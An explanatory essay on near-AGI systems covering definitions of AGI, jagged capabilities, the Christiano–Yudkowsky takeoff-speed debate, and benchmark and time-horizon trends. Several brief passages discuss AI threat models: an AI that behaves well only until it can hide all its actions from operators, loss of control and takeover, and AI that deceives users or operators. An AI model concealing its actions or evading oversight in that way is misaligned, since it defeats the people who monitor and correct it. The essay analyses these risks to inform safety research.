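# Near-AGI systems and their risks: how impact may change as AI approaches general intelligence

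## What counts as near-AGI, and what the claim says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as writing, planning, programming and research. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build it. A near-AGI system matches or beats skilled people at many cognitive tasks but still fails at some important ones. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people, or even large organisations of people, at nearly all cognitive tasks.

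Discussions of AI risk often start with AGI or more capable systems. Some researchers think they should start earlier, because a system slightly short of AGI could do almost as much good, and almost as much harm, as AGI. To judge that claim, we need to consider separately how far a system's capability is from AGI's and how far its risks are. Capability is what a system can do when tested, and risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For example, an AI that forgets everything it learned last week could be years from AGI and still be good enough at hacking to shut down a hospital.

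### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). People have since proposed many more definitions.

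One family of definitions compares the system with a person. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. That is a lower standard than matching skilled people, since the median person is not a skilled programmer or lawyer.

METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets a much higher bar. It counts a system as AGI only if the system can take over nearly all the non-manual work that experts do, including difficult projects that run for months. Because of that last requirement, a system could give expert answers to every question that takes an afternoon and still not qualify.

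A third approach treats AGI as arriving in stages. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels of performance, from "Emerging" (roughly the level of an unskilled person) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person), but only two classes of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality also comes in degrees and proposed five levels of it. If both performance and generality are graded, a system can be near AGI in more than one way. It might be expert at four-fifths of all tasks and hopeless at the rest, or passable at everything and expert at nothing.

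Finally, some people define AGI by breadth alone. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Those models were barely articulate, but users could ask them to do almost anything, and he takes "general" to mean that open-endedness. A pocket calculator is too narrow to count, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

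OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much depends on the choice of definition. When the company launched it on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

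Astra is AGI by Agüera y Arcas's standard, as were its predecessors for several years, but not by METR's. The relevant measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, puts Astra's time horizon at 12 hours for a 50% success rate and 70 minutes for 80%. A three-month project is far longer, at around 500 working hours for one person, and few employers would accept a 50% chance of failure.

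It is less clear whether Astra meets the median-human standard. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a player can work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI also reports 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but without a median person's scores for comparison, these results don't show whether Astra meets the standard. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

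People can also easily credit one system with another's work. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, within days of the Astra launch. AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model found the proof, and that Astra formalised and checked it.

These differences affect forecasts and policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Most of that 69-year gap presumably reflects the difference between machines being able to do a job and actually replacing the people who do it. The report therefore separates three events: a capability first existing, probably inside the company that built it; its deployment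 in products and workplaces; and measurable change in society. It also cites war games from 2024 in which players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Jaggedness

Near-AGI systems are hard to place on any of these scales because their abilities are uneven, which researchers call jaggedness. A system is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, in a pattern that people would not expect.

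The name comes from a field experiment with management consultants, summarised in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. According to the paper, small changes in phrasing or formatting can also make a model fail where it would otherwise have succeeded, so users often cannot tell in advance which result they will get.

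Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is similar in some ways. The model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A different kind of gap appears when the work lasts for months. 虎嗅网 describes an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

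An average score can be a misleading measure of how far a jagged system is from AGI. Suppose two systems are tested on ten abilities. System A scores 90 on nine of them and zero on the tenth, while System B scores 81 on all ten. Both average 81, but B can make a fair attempt at any job, while A fails at every job that needs the tenth ability.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult and gives ten abilities equal weight in its score. A realistic version of system A could therefore score 90% overall with a zero for long-term memory storage, which would in effect give it amnesia. Changing the averaging rule changes the total but does not solve the problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports scores of 58%, 24% or 0% for the same GPT-5 profile, depending on how heavily the rule penalized weak abilities.

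Burnell and colleagues propose replacing the single number with a profile of ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. They would compare the system on each faculty with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A profile is more informative, but it does not show how long the remaining gaps will take to close. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. For example, a system that lacks memory would get the same score whether one good idea could solve the problem next year or a solution would take a decade.

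### Two meanings of "asymptotic"

An asymptote is a line that a curve gets ever closer to without reaching. The word can describe the approach to AGI in two largely unrelated ways.

One curve shows capability flattening over time. Each year's progress closes part of the remaining gap to human level, but the steps get smaller, and the system may never reach that level. The other curve shows impact rising faster and faster as capability grows and the last missing abilities are added. Impact here means what changes in the world, for good or ill, because a system exists and people use it.

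A toy model shows why impact might grow faster as AI approaches general intelligence. Suppose a job has 100 equal steps, and a person has to do every step that the AI cannot. When the AI can do 80, the person does 20. When it can do 90, the person does only 10 and finishes twice as many jobs in a day. Output doubles each time the number of steps left to the person halves. If customers instead paid for each step separately, impact would be proportional to capability.

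The table puts these together. All the numbers are invented. Capability is the number of steps out of 100 that the AI can do, and each impact row starts at 100.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability flattens** | 80 | 90 | 95 | 97.5 |
| Impact, if proportional | 100 | 113 | 119 | 122 |
| Impact, if steepening | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| **Capability rises steadily** | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
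| Impact, if proportional | 100 | 106 | 113 | 119 |
| Impact, if steepening | 100 | 133 | 200 | 400 |

Capability can level off without impact growing any faster, in which case the scenario ends at 122. Impact can also grow faster while capability keeps rising by five points a year, even near human level. The awkward case is when both happen, because annual gains in test scores shrink from five points to two and a half, which looks like stagnation, while impact doubles every year.

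Neither curve should be taken literally. The toy model gives infinite output at 100 steps out of 100, but a real economy would run short of something else first. The other curve flattens, but Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at human level is unlikely, because developers can copy and speed up software in ways that have no equivalent for brains.

The two meanings also have opposite implications for near-AGI risk. If capability flattens just below human level, near-AGI systems will be around for a long time, perhaps permanently, and their risks will matter most. If impact steepens instead, most of the effect comes in the last few steps, so a near-AGI system is much less consequential than AGI. But harm need not follow the same curve as useful work, because a criminal can use an AI that does one dangerous thing well even if it can't do most other tasks.

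### The claim, premise by premise

The case for studying near-AGI risks now runs as follows.

1. Near-AGI systems will exist before AGI does.
2. They can cause much of the same harm as AGI.
3. The interval between them and AGI is either long enough for that harm to matter, or so short that preparation has to come before it begins.
4. So risk analysis should cover near-AGI systems now.

Premise 1 has serious opponents, even though it sounds trivial. *Foom & Doom 1* sets out the view that today's language models will not lead to AGI. On this view, the dangerous system will come from a fairly simple idea that nobody has found yet, and it will go from unimpressive to overwhelming with very little further research and no earlier deployment. Language models may well precede it, but they would be near AGI only in the sense that they came earlier. People who think AGI is already here also reject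 the premise.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is known for a version of it in which a slightly worse AGI would matter almost as much. Sarma and colleagues support a weaker form, writing that "dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition", and Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI that can engineer a pandemic or run a cyberwar could arrive before or after AGI. METR is more guarded, saying that pre-AGI systems could pose the same kinds of risk "to lesser degrees".

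The sharpest disagreement is about loss of control, where AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. *Four Phases of AGI* divides progress into four blurry bands and judges that humanity would win a struggle for power against below-human systems and probably against human-level ones. It considers the outcome a toss-up only once systems are moderately superhuman. Anyone who accepts that ranking and worries mainly about AI taking over will deny that near-AGI systems threaten the same harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", dispute premise 2 for a different reason. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt, whatever a system can do in a test.

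Although premise 3 covers both long and short intervals, it can fail if the interval is so brief that no preparation specific to it would be useful. *Four Phases of AGI* suggests that the range of human-level ability may be as narrow as visible light in the electromagnetic spectrum. Someone who expects AI to cross that range in weeks could reasonably skip near-AGI systems and prepare for superintelligence directly.

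Reaching the conclusion in 4 also requires assuming that the benefits of analysis and preparation outweigh the drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues present the opposing argument that money spent on speculative scenarios is not available for present problems, and that premature rules favour large incumbents over start-ups. Someone who accepts this argument can grant all three premises and still want to wait. The same report includes the reply that some preparations, such as developing the expertise to evaluate AI systems, are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050.

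## The argument that a slightly worse AGI would matter almost as much

Christiano made his version of the claim in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Christiano thought weaker systems would transform the world before anyone built AGI. Many people who worried about AI at the time expected the world to look fairly normal until AGI arrived, and then to change almost overnight.

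His argument has three steps:

1. A worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so it comes first.
2. A slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an impact as AGI.
3. So AI transforms the world before AGI arrives.

Competition gives people a reason to build a slightly worse AGI sooner. If a company can raise $10 billion to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, a rival could probably have raised $5 billion six months earlier to train one capable of transforming it, and would have earned huge profits for those six months. Christiano gave this example without the dollar amounts. He made the same point about military power, since anyone hoping to dominate the world with AGI would risk losing to a rival who had built something nearly as good earlier and for less money.

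The argument is strongest in a field where many groups compete and have already found the easy improvements. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online, using AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as one test case. Christiano attributed its sudden success to a lack of earlier competition, since a single programmer could write the best Go software until a large laboratory took up the problem. He didn't expect AGI to arrive as suddenly, because he thought companies would be investing trillions of dollars in AI by then.

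### "Slow takeoff" means earlier impact

People call Christiano's view "slow takeoff", which is misleading because the view predicts more change in the years before superintelligence than fast takeoff does. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 under either view, 2037 looks much like today in a fast takeoff but is already chaotic in a slow one, because systems a little short of AGI have been at work for years.

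A continuous takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but dangerous. Tom Davidson, whose model the post describes, expects only about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, called this framing disingenuous. The framing holds the date of superintelligence fixed, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. If Yudkowsky's fast takeoff came in 2035 and Christiano's slow takeoff ran from 2036 to 2040, the fast one would change the world first.

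Christiano also proposed a test. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubled in a single year (100%). He similarly predicted that an eight-year doubling (9% a year) would come before a two-year doubling (41%). World output currently doubles about every 25 years, or just under 3% a year.

The word "complete" means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. This matters because, in a growing economy, any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year period in which it at least doubles. For example, if output grows by 15%, 20%, 25% and 40% in successive years and then by 100%, it multiplies by 2.4 over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If the first four figures are instead 4%, 5%, 8% and 15%, output rises by only 36% before the year in which it doubles, so the takeoff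 is fast.

The second path shows that the test is crude. Growth of 15% would be far above anything the world economy has experienced, and everyone would notice it, yet the test counts that path as a fast takeoff. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, calls the definition arbitrary and says that people add unstated assumptions to it, such as the idea that a slow takeoff makes AI easier to control. He would rather forecast the dates of milestones such as the automation of coding, of all AI research and of nearly the whole economy.

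Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from 2022, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that his prediction was right at 69%. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until AI killed everyone.

### The nuclear pile and the Wright brothers

Yudkowsky largely grants the first premise. He says one can always find an earlier device that nearly worked, but that it often had almost none of the later device's effects. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942. He says the pile was almost critical about an hour before it became critical.

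In a nuclear pile, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and the factor is 0.999, the expected number left after 10,000 generations is 1,000 × 0.999^10,000, or about 0.05, so the reaction has died out. If the factor is 1.001, the expected number is about 22 million.

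Yudkowsky thinks there could be a threshold for AI that improves AI. A system just below it would find a few improvements and then stop finding more, while in a system just above it, each improvement would lead to more than one other. Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up research. Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre AI could come a month earlier, or an hour earlier.

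In the chain-reaction analogy, crossing the threshold is not enough to produce an overnight change. With a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. A neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but if a round of AI improvement took a month, the same doubling would take 58 years. For an overnight change, the rounds must be very short or the factor well above one. Yudkowsky expects this because once somebody has a working AI, they can run it on 100 times as many chips, and it might think some thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person.

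Astral Codex Ten questions the analogy for a different reason. A nuclear pile loses neutrons, but an AI keeps the improvements it has already made. Any AI that can keep improving itself is therefore above the threshold in some sense, and the important question is how long each improvement takes. On this view, a person with unlimited time and the ability to edit their own brain would also be "critical", though they would improve very slowly.

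Yudkowsky's second example is the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The brothers built prototypes before the 1903 Flyer, but none that made the same powered flights 80% slower. The Flyer is a fair example of a sudden gain in capability. It is a poor example of a sudden impact, because its first flight lasted only 12 seconds and the first scheduled passenger airline started about a decade later.

He also challenged Christiano's supporters to name a precursor that had most of the ideas and a reasonable share of the impact. He knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. These examples are weaker than they look, because users of networks and online shops tend to cluster around whichever one is ahead. Amazon's lead over a near-copy is therefore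 little evidence of how much a slightly worse Amazon would have been worth if the real one had not existed yet. That second case is closer to near-AGI, because a near-AGI system would have the market to itself until AGI arrived.

Some of the thresholds Yudkowsky has in mind depend on an AI's circumstances rather than on a sudden change in the AI itself. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to behave well, since its operators would notice the other 5%. Once it could hide everything, it could misbehave without being caught. Its behaviour might therefore change suddenly even if its ability to conceal things improved smoothly.

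Regulation is another such threshold. Yudkowsky says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but must wait much longer for permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change very little. Similarly, a superhuman translator would not remove the legal barriers to migration. He therefore expects institutions to keep people from using weaker AI until somebody builds an AI powerful enough to ignore them. This is his best argument against the second premise because it doesn't require any jump in the technology.

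### Chimpanzees

Chimpanzees are biologically close to humans, with brains about a third the size of ours, but they have almost no economic effect. Yudkowsky says they have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of our impact. If near-AGI systems compared to AGI as chimpanzees do to humans, they would be nearly useless, and people would get little warning before AGI arrived.

Christiano considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff. He answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving more offspring, not for usefulness. A chimpanzee that is slightly better at passing on knowledge gains little from it, even if a whole group of such chimpanzees would eventually do very well. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology but that natural selection did not favour. Developers do select AI for usefulness, so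 if a simple change would make their product ten times better, they will probably make it.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates this argument with a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. Such a jump can only happen if the managers have ignored profit for years, which AI companies don't do.

Yudkowsky replied that the existence of humans shows that a small change in a mind's design can bring a huge gain in generality. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, yet it needed only a fairly small number of genetic changes to turn an ape into something that could build a nuclear power station. AI developers might come across such a change before their weaker systems have had time to transform anything.

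Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took part in the same series of debates, had already criticised Christiano's answer in more detail. He split it into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, meaning knowledge that each generation learns from the last. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that makes their systems much more capable. He gave the first claim a probability of 50% and the second 30%. If Christiano's answer depends on both claims and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of being right by Ngo's estimates.

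Ngo's doubts about the first claim come partly from research on how animals copy skills. If a skill passes from one learner to the next and each has a 90% chance of copying it correctly, the expected length of the chain is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 learners. At 95%, the expected length is 20. A small improvement in memory or attention can therefore double how long a skill survives, so culture could become useful quite suddenly even if evolution had favoured it all along. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so catching a fish would become teachable long before building a house, and the total number of skills might still grow gradually.

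Ngo pointed out that AI researchers miss things too. Much of the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limitations. If researchers discover an overlooked idea late, they can immediately apply it with far more computing power than their predecessors had, which makes the jump larger. Developers also may not be able to select for the abilities they want. They might train AI on tasks that are easy to score and hope that it becomes good at other things, and those other abilities could then appear as suddenly as human abilities did.

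The most persuasive response to Ngo is that human technology improved suddenly because evolution wasn't selecting for it, not because evolution was clumsy. Similarly, a physics student's abstract algebra may improve suddenly once they need it for relativity, because they had been studying something else until then. Christiano's argument requires developers to aim at usefulness, which they can do while making plenty of mistakes. This seems right to me for commercial abilities, but it covers fewer of the dangerous ones. No company deliberately selects its models for the ability to deceive their operators, so that ability could improve suddenly for the same reason that human technology did.

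Ngo became only slightly more inclined to expect a fast takeoff, because he was unsure that he had picked the right two questions. He also noted that Christiano's "slow" scenario was faster than almost any mainstream forecast.

### How often technology jumps

Both men relied heavily on historical examples, and there are plenty to support each side. A more systematic approach is to count how often progress has jumped. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. If a battery's capacity had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention added 20, that would be a ten-year discontinuity.

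AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) describes the base rate of large discontinuities across all technologies as "extremely low". It finds no convincing argument that the rate is higher for AI, though it considers the question open. This supports Christiano's default assumption, which depends on most technologies having useful precursors, as they apparently do.

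He calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT, while the largest conventional bombs of the war weighed about ten tons. A slightly worse atomic bomb, with too little uranium to sustain a chain reaction, would have done almost nothing.

Even so, the jump in impact was smaller than the jump in explosive power. In March 1945, around 300 American bombers killed around 100,000 people in a single night by dropping incendiaries on Tokyo. That toll was comparable to Hiroshima's, where one aircraft dropped the bomb. Historians disagree about how much the atomic bombs contributed to Japan's surrender, compared with the firebombing, the naval blockade and the Soviet invasion of Manchuria. So the best historical case for a fast takeoff is partly one in which people could already do something almost as terrible with more resources.

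Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject the comparison with nuclear weapons altogether. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no capability threshold has particular significance, and that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Christiano that AI's impact would not jump suddenly at a threshold, but disagree with him about how large that impact would be.

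Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned the relevance of the base rate in a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that whether there is an algorithm within reach that needs little compute for human-level scientific reasoning is a fact about the physical world. The history of ships and batteries can show that such finds are rare, but it offers little evidence about whether this one exists.

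The results also depend on what people measure. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the GPT models OpenAI released up to 2020 mostly continued an existing trend on it. The writer Gwern Branwen, another reader, replied that the trend didn't show at what point a model would become useful rather than a toy. Perplexity could improve smoothly from one model to the next even if there were a sudden change in what people can do with the models. Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast money, jobs or any other benchmark, and that Yudkowsky should name a better measure if he had one.

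The idea of a crowded field has a similar problem. Christiano can explain away a jump by saying that few people had been working on the problem. In 1903, for instance, few people were building powered aircraft but plenty were building balloons and airships, so the size of the field depends on whether it is defined as powered aircraft or flight in general. Unless somebody specifies the field in advance, it is hard to know what evidence would count against his view. AI is now a crowded field by any reasonable standard, but a particular approach within it might not be.

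### Which impacts would be almost as large?

The second premise treats impact as one quantity, but it is more plausible for some kinds of impact than others. It is quite plausible for sales, because a superhuman translator that makes occasional mistakes would still be worth a great deal. Even Yudkowsky accepts that somebody might make a lot of money from one shortly before the end of the world. The premise is less plausible for total world output, because a translator can be very profitable even if the translation industry is the only one whose output doubles.

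For some harms, it hardly matters how an AI compares with AGI, as long as it is capable enough to cause them. For example, an AI that attacks a hospital's computers has to get past the hospital's defences. A near-AGI system that got in could do about as much damage to that hospital as an AGI could. But if the defences were slightly too good for the near-AGI system, it would do no damage.

Taking over the world is the hardest case for this argument. Yudkowsky's example of concealment suggests that a system just short of being able to succeed would not try, so people would see no smaller version of the disaster first. Christiano thinks the weaker system would usually reach the same result itself. He argues that if some AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then one that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier and would have done it first. On his view, the system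 to worry about is less impressive than the one most people imagine. This would make near-AGI systems more dangerous than they are on Yudkowsky's view, even though Christiano is the more optimistic of the two.

Christiano's growth test can't distinguish between these cases. In a discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, an essay about AI's effect on the economy, one reader distinguished slow takeoffs that affect the economy from those that don't. In the second kind, AI's abilities improve gradually for years while output barely changes. Someone who looked only at GDP would call this a fast takeoff, even though a bank whose systems kept getting hacked would have had plenty of warning.

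### How participants judged the debate in 2025 and 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky had difficulty finding anything to bet on. Astral Codex Ten observed that Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everybody suddenly died, so their predictions would look identical until the last moment. They eventually bet on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did.

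AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky won. Christiano had said beforehand that this might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors, rather than the gradual pace of model improvement, were limiting AI.

Some participants in the debate thought that broader evidence also supported Yudkowsky. One argued in 2026 that people in 2021 would have been amazed both by that year's coding agents and by how little the agents had changed, since most white-collar work went on much as before even though anyone could buy these systems at a reasonable price. A commenter had made a similar point in 2025, noting that models were passing harder and harder benchmarks before they had any widespread economic effect.

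Others thought Christiano's predictions looked slightly better. He had predicted that coding assistants would improve step by step from nearly useless to very useful, and that investment in AI would become enormous long before AGI, and both have happened. He also wrongly predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose its large profit margins. In reply to the argument about coding agents, one participant estimated that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4% of US GDP and tripling every year. Three more years at that rate would take it above 10% of today's GDP.

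The same participant recalled that Christiano had expected revenue of more than $10 trillion before AI could easily take over the world. The participant now considered that unlikely but expected revenue to pass $1 trillion. Whether this would vindicate either Christiano or Yudkowsky depends on whether their errors are measured in dollars or as ratios. Christiano would be wrong by about $9 trillion, or a factor of ten, and Yudkowsky's picture of an economy that mostly keeps AI out might be wrong by a larger factor.

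If AGI arrives soon, little time remains for a slow takeoff as the growth test defines it. If output were to double in 2029, a slow takeoff would require it to have doubled already between 2025 and the end of 2028, and there is no sign of that. Some participants have responded by expecting AGI later, and others by expecting a fast takeoff. Some say that takeoff has already begun, in a form that nobody modelled, because systems short of AGI are superhuman at tasks that were supposed to require it. Others reply that the world is plainly not transformed, so if this is a takeoff, it would count as fast by Christiano's definition.

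I think the second premise has held up poorly for total output so far, but much better in particular fields. Mathematicians, unlike most other people, are already dealing with something close to the impact Christiano described, years before people agree that AGI has arrived. Yudkowsky was right that useful systems could exist for years without noticeably affecting GDP. His claim that a critical threshold lies further ahead remains untested, because he also expected ordinary progress up to that point.

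*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI risk*, a post from 2022, argued that in a slow takeoff companies would run into many of the problems of controlling AI while their systems were still too weak to be catastrophic. Companies would then do much of the research for commercial reasons, and people worried about extinction could concentrate on whatever was neglected. In a fast takeoff, the danger would never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, and those people would have to do most of the work. But the early warnings that make a slow takeoff safer could arrive without an economic boom, because a company can discover that its AI deceives users even if the AI has no measurable effect on world output.

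## Whether progress slows as AI nears human level

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would reach human level, but neither expected it to stall just below. Others do expect progress to slow there, which would make the near-AGI period much longer.

### Why progress might flatten

A language model first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in text that people have written. Developers may run short of good text for this stage, called pretraining, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that this will happen later this decade. Text from existing models is a risky substitute because training on it can make today's systems worse. More capable models, however, might produce useful data through simulations.

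A data shortage would matter because better data has contributed a lot to past progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public datasets and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Some of the gain from data came from filtering web pages more carefully, which developers could continue to do even without new pages.

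Even unlimited human text might not be enough for AI to exceed human level. A model that perfectly predicts what a competent accountant would write can do the accountant's work, but it has no obvious reason to do better. Developers get around this with a second training stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. The model can then find methods that nobody has written down, as long as its attempts can be scored.

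Results are easy to check in computer code and mathematics. A model can learn from 86,400 results a day if each test takes one second to run, but from only one result a year if the task is to choose a research direction and it takes a year to find out whether the choice was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives research directions as an example of work for which reinforcement learning is hard to use.

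Recent progress has been consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up on three of them, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. On those three, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The paper found no speed-up on the fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but Epoch had only about a year of data on it from before reasoning models.

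Making a system reliable also takes a lot of effort. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for about five years, calls this the "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work, so getting from 90% to 99% is as hard as getting to 90% was. He had taken a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, and more than a decade later he still did not consider self-driving solved.

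Suppose a self-driving car needs help on 100 of every 1,000 trips. One round of work cuts this to 10, the next to 1 and the one after that to 0.1. Progress is steady in the sense that each round removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, but for the same effort, the first round prevents 90 failures per 1,000 trips and the third prevents 0.9. The remaining failures are also harder to study, because collecting 100 examples takes 1,000 trips when the car is 90% reliable and 100,000 when it is 99.9% reliable.

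The last few gains in reliability can still matter more than all the earlier ones. A car that needs help on 1% of trips is useful if someone inside can take over, but it can't work as a driverless taxi. Other uses require far less reliability, including attacks that a criminal can attempt repeatedly.

### Tests that stop at 100%

Test scores can also flatten simply because nobody can score more than 100%. Suppose an AI's odds of answering a question correctly triple every year. If it starts at 50%, it scores 75%, 90%, 96.4% and 98.8% over the next four years. The annual gain falls from 25 points to about 2, even though the odds keep tripling.

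Several tests are now at or near their maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. Astra's successors cannot score noticeably higher on either test, however capable they are.

To show that an ability itself has stopped improving, researchers need a test on which models could still score much higher. If several generations of models all scored 60% on questions that skilled people answer correctly, that would be good evidence of a plateau. If they all scored 99%, researchers would need a harder test to tell whether the ability was still improving.

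### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, because METR can always add longer tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI on every task six times and fits a curve to the success rate at each task length. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the curve crosses 50% at tasks that take people two hours. The AI usually works several times faster than people do.

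METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

METR published new measurements in November 2026, after adding much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is more than three times the 12 hours that 虎嗅网 gave for Astra, and the change in tasks may explain some of the difference.

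If the trend continued, a 40-hour horizon would grow to 500 hours, roughly a three-month project, in about 13 months. Progress has beaten some expectations. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March a new model had already reached about 12 hours and the forecast looked much too conservative.

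The 12-hour estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's old task set contained few tasks that long. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time is much more certain than the horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

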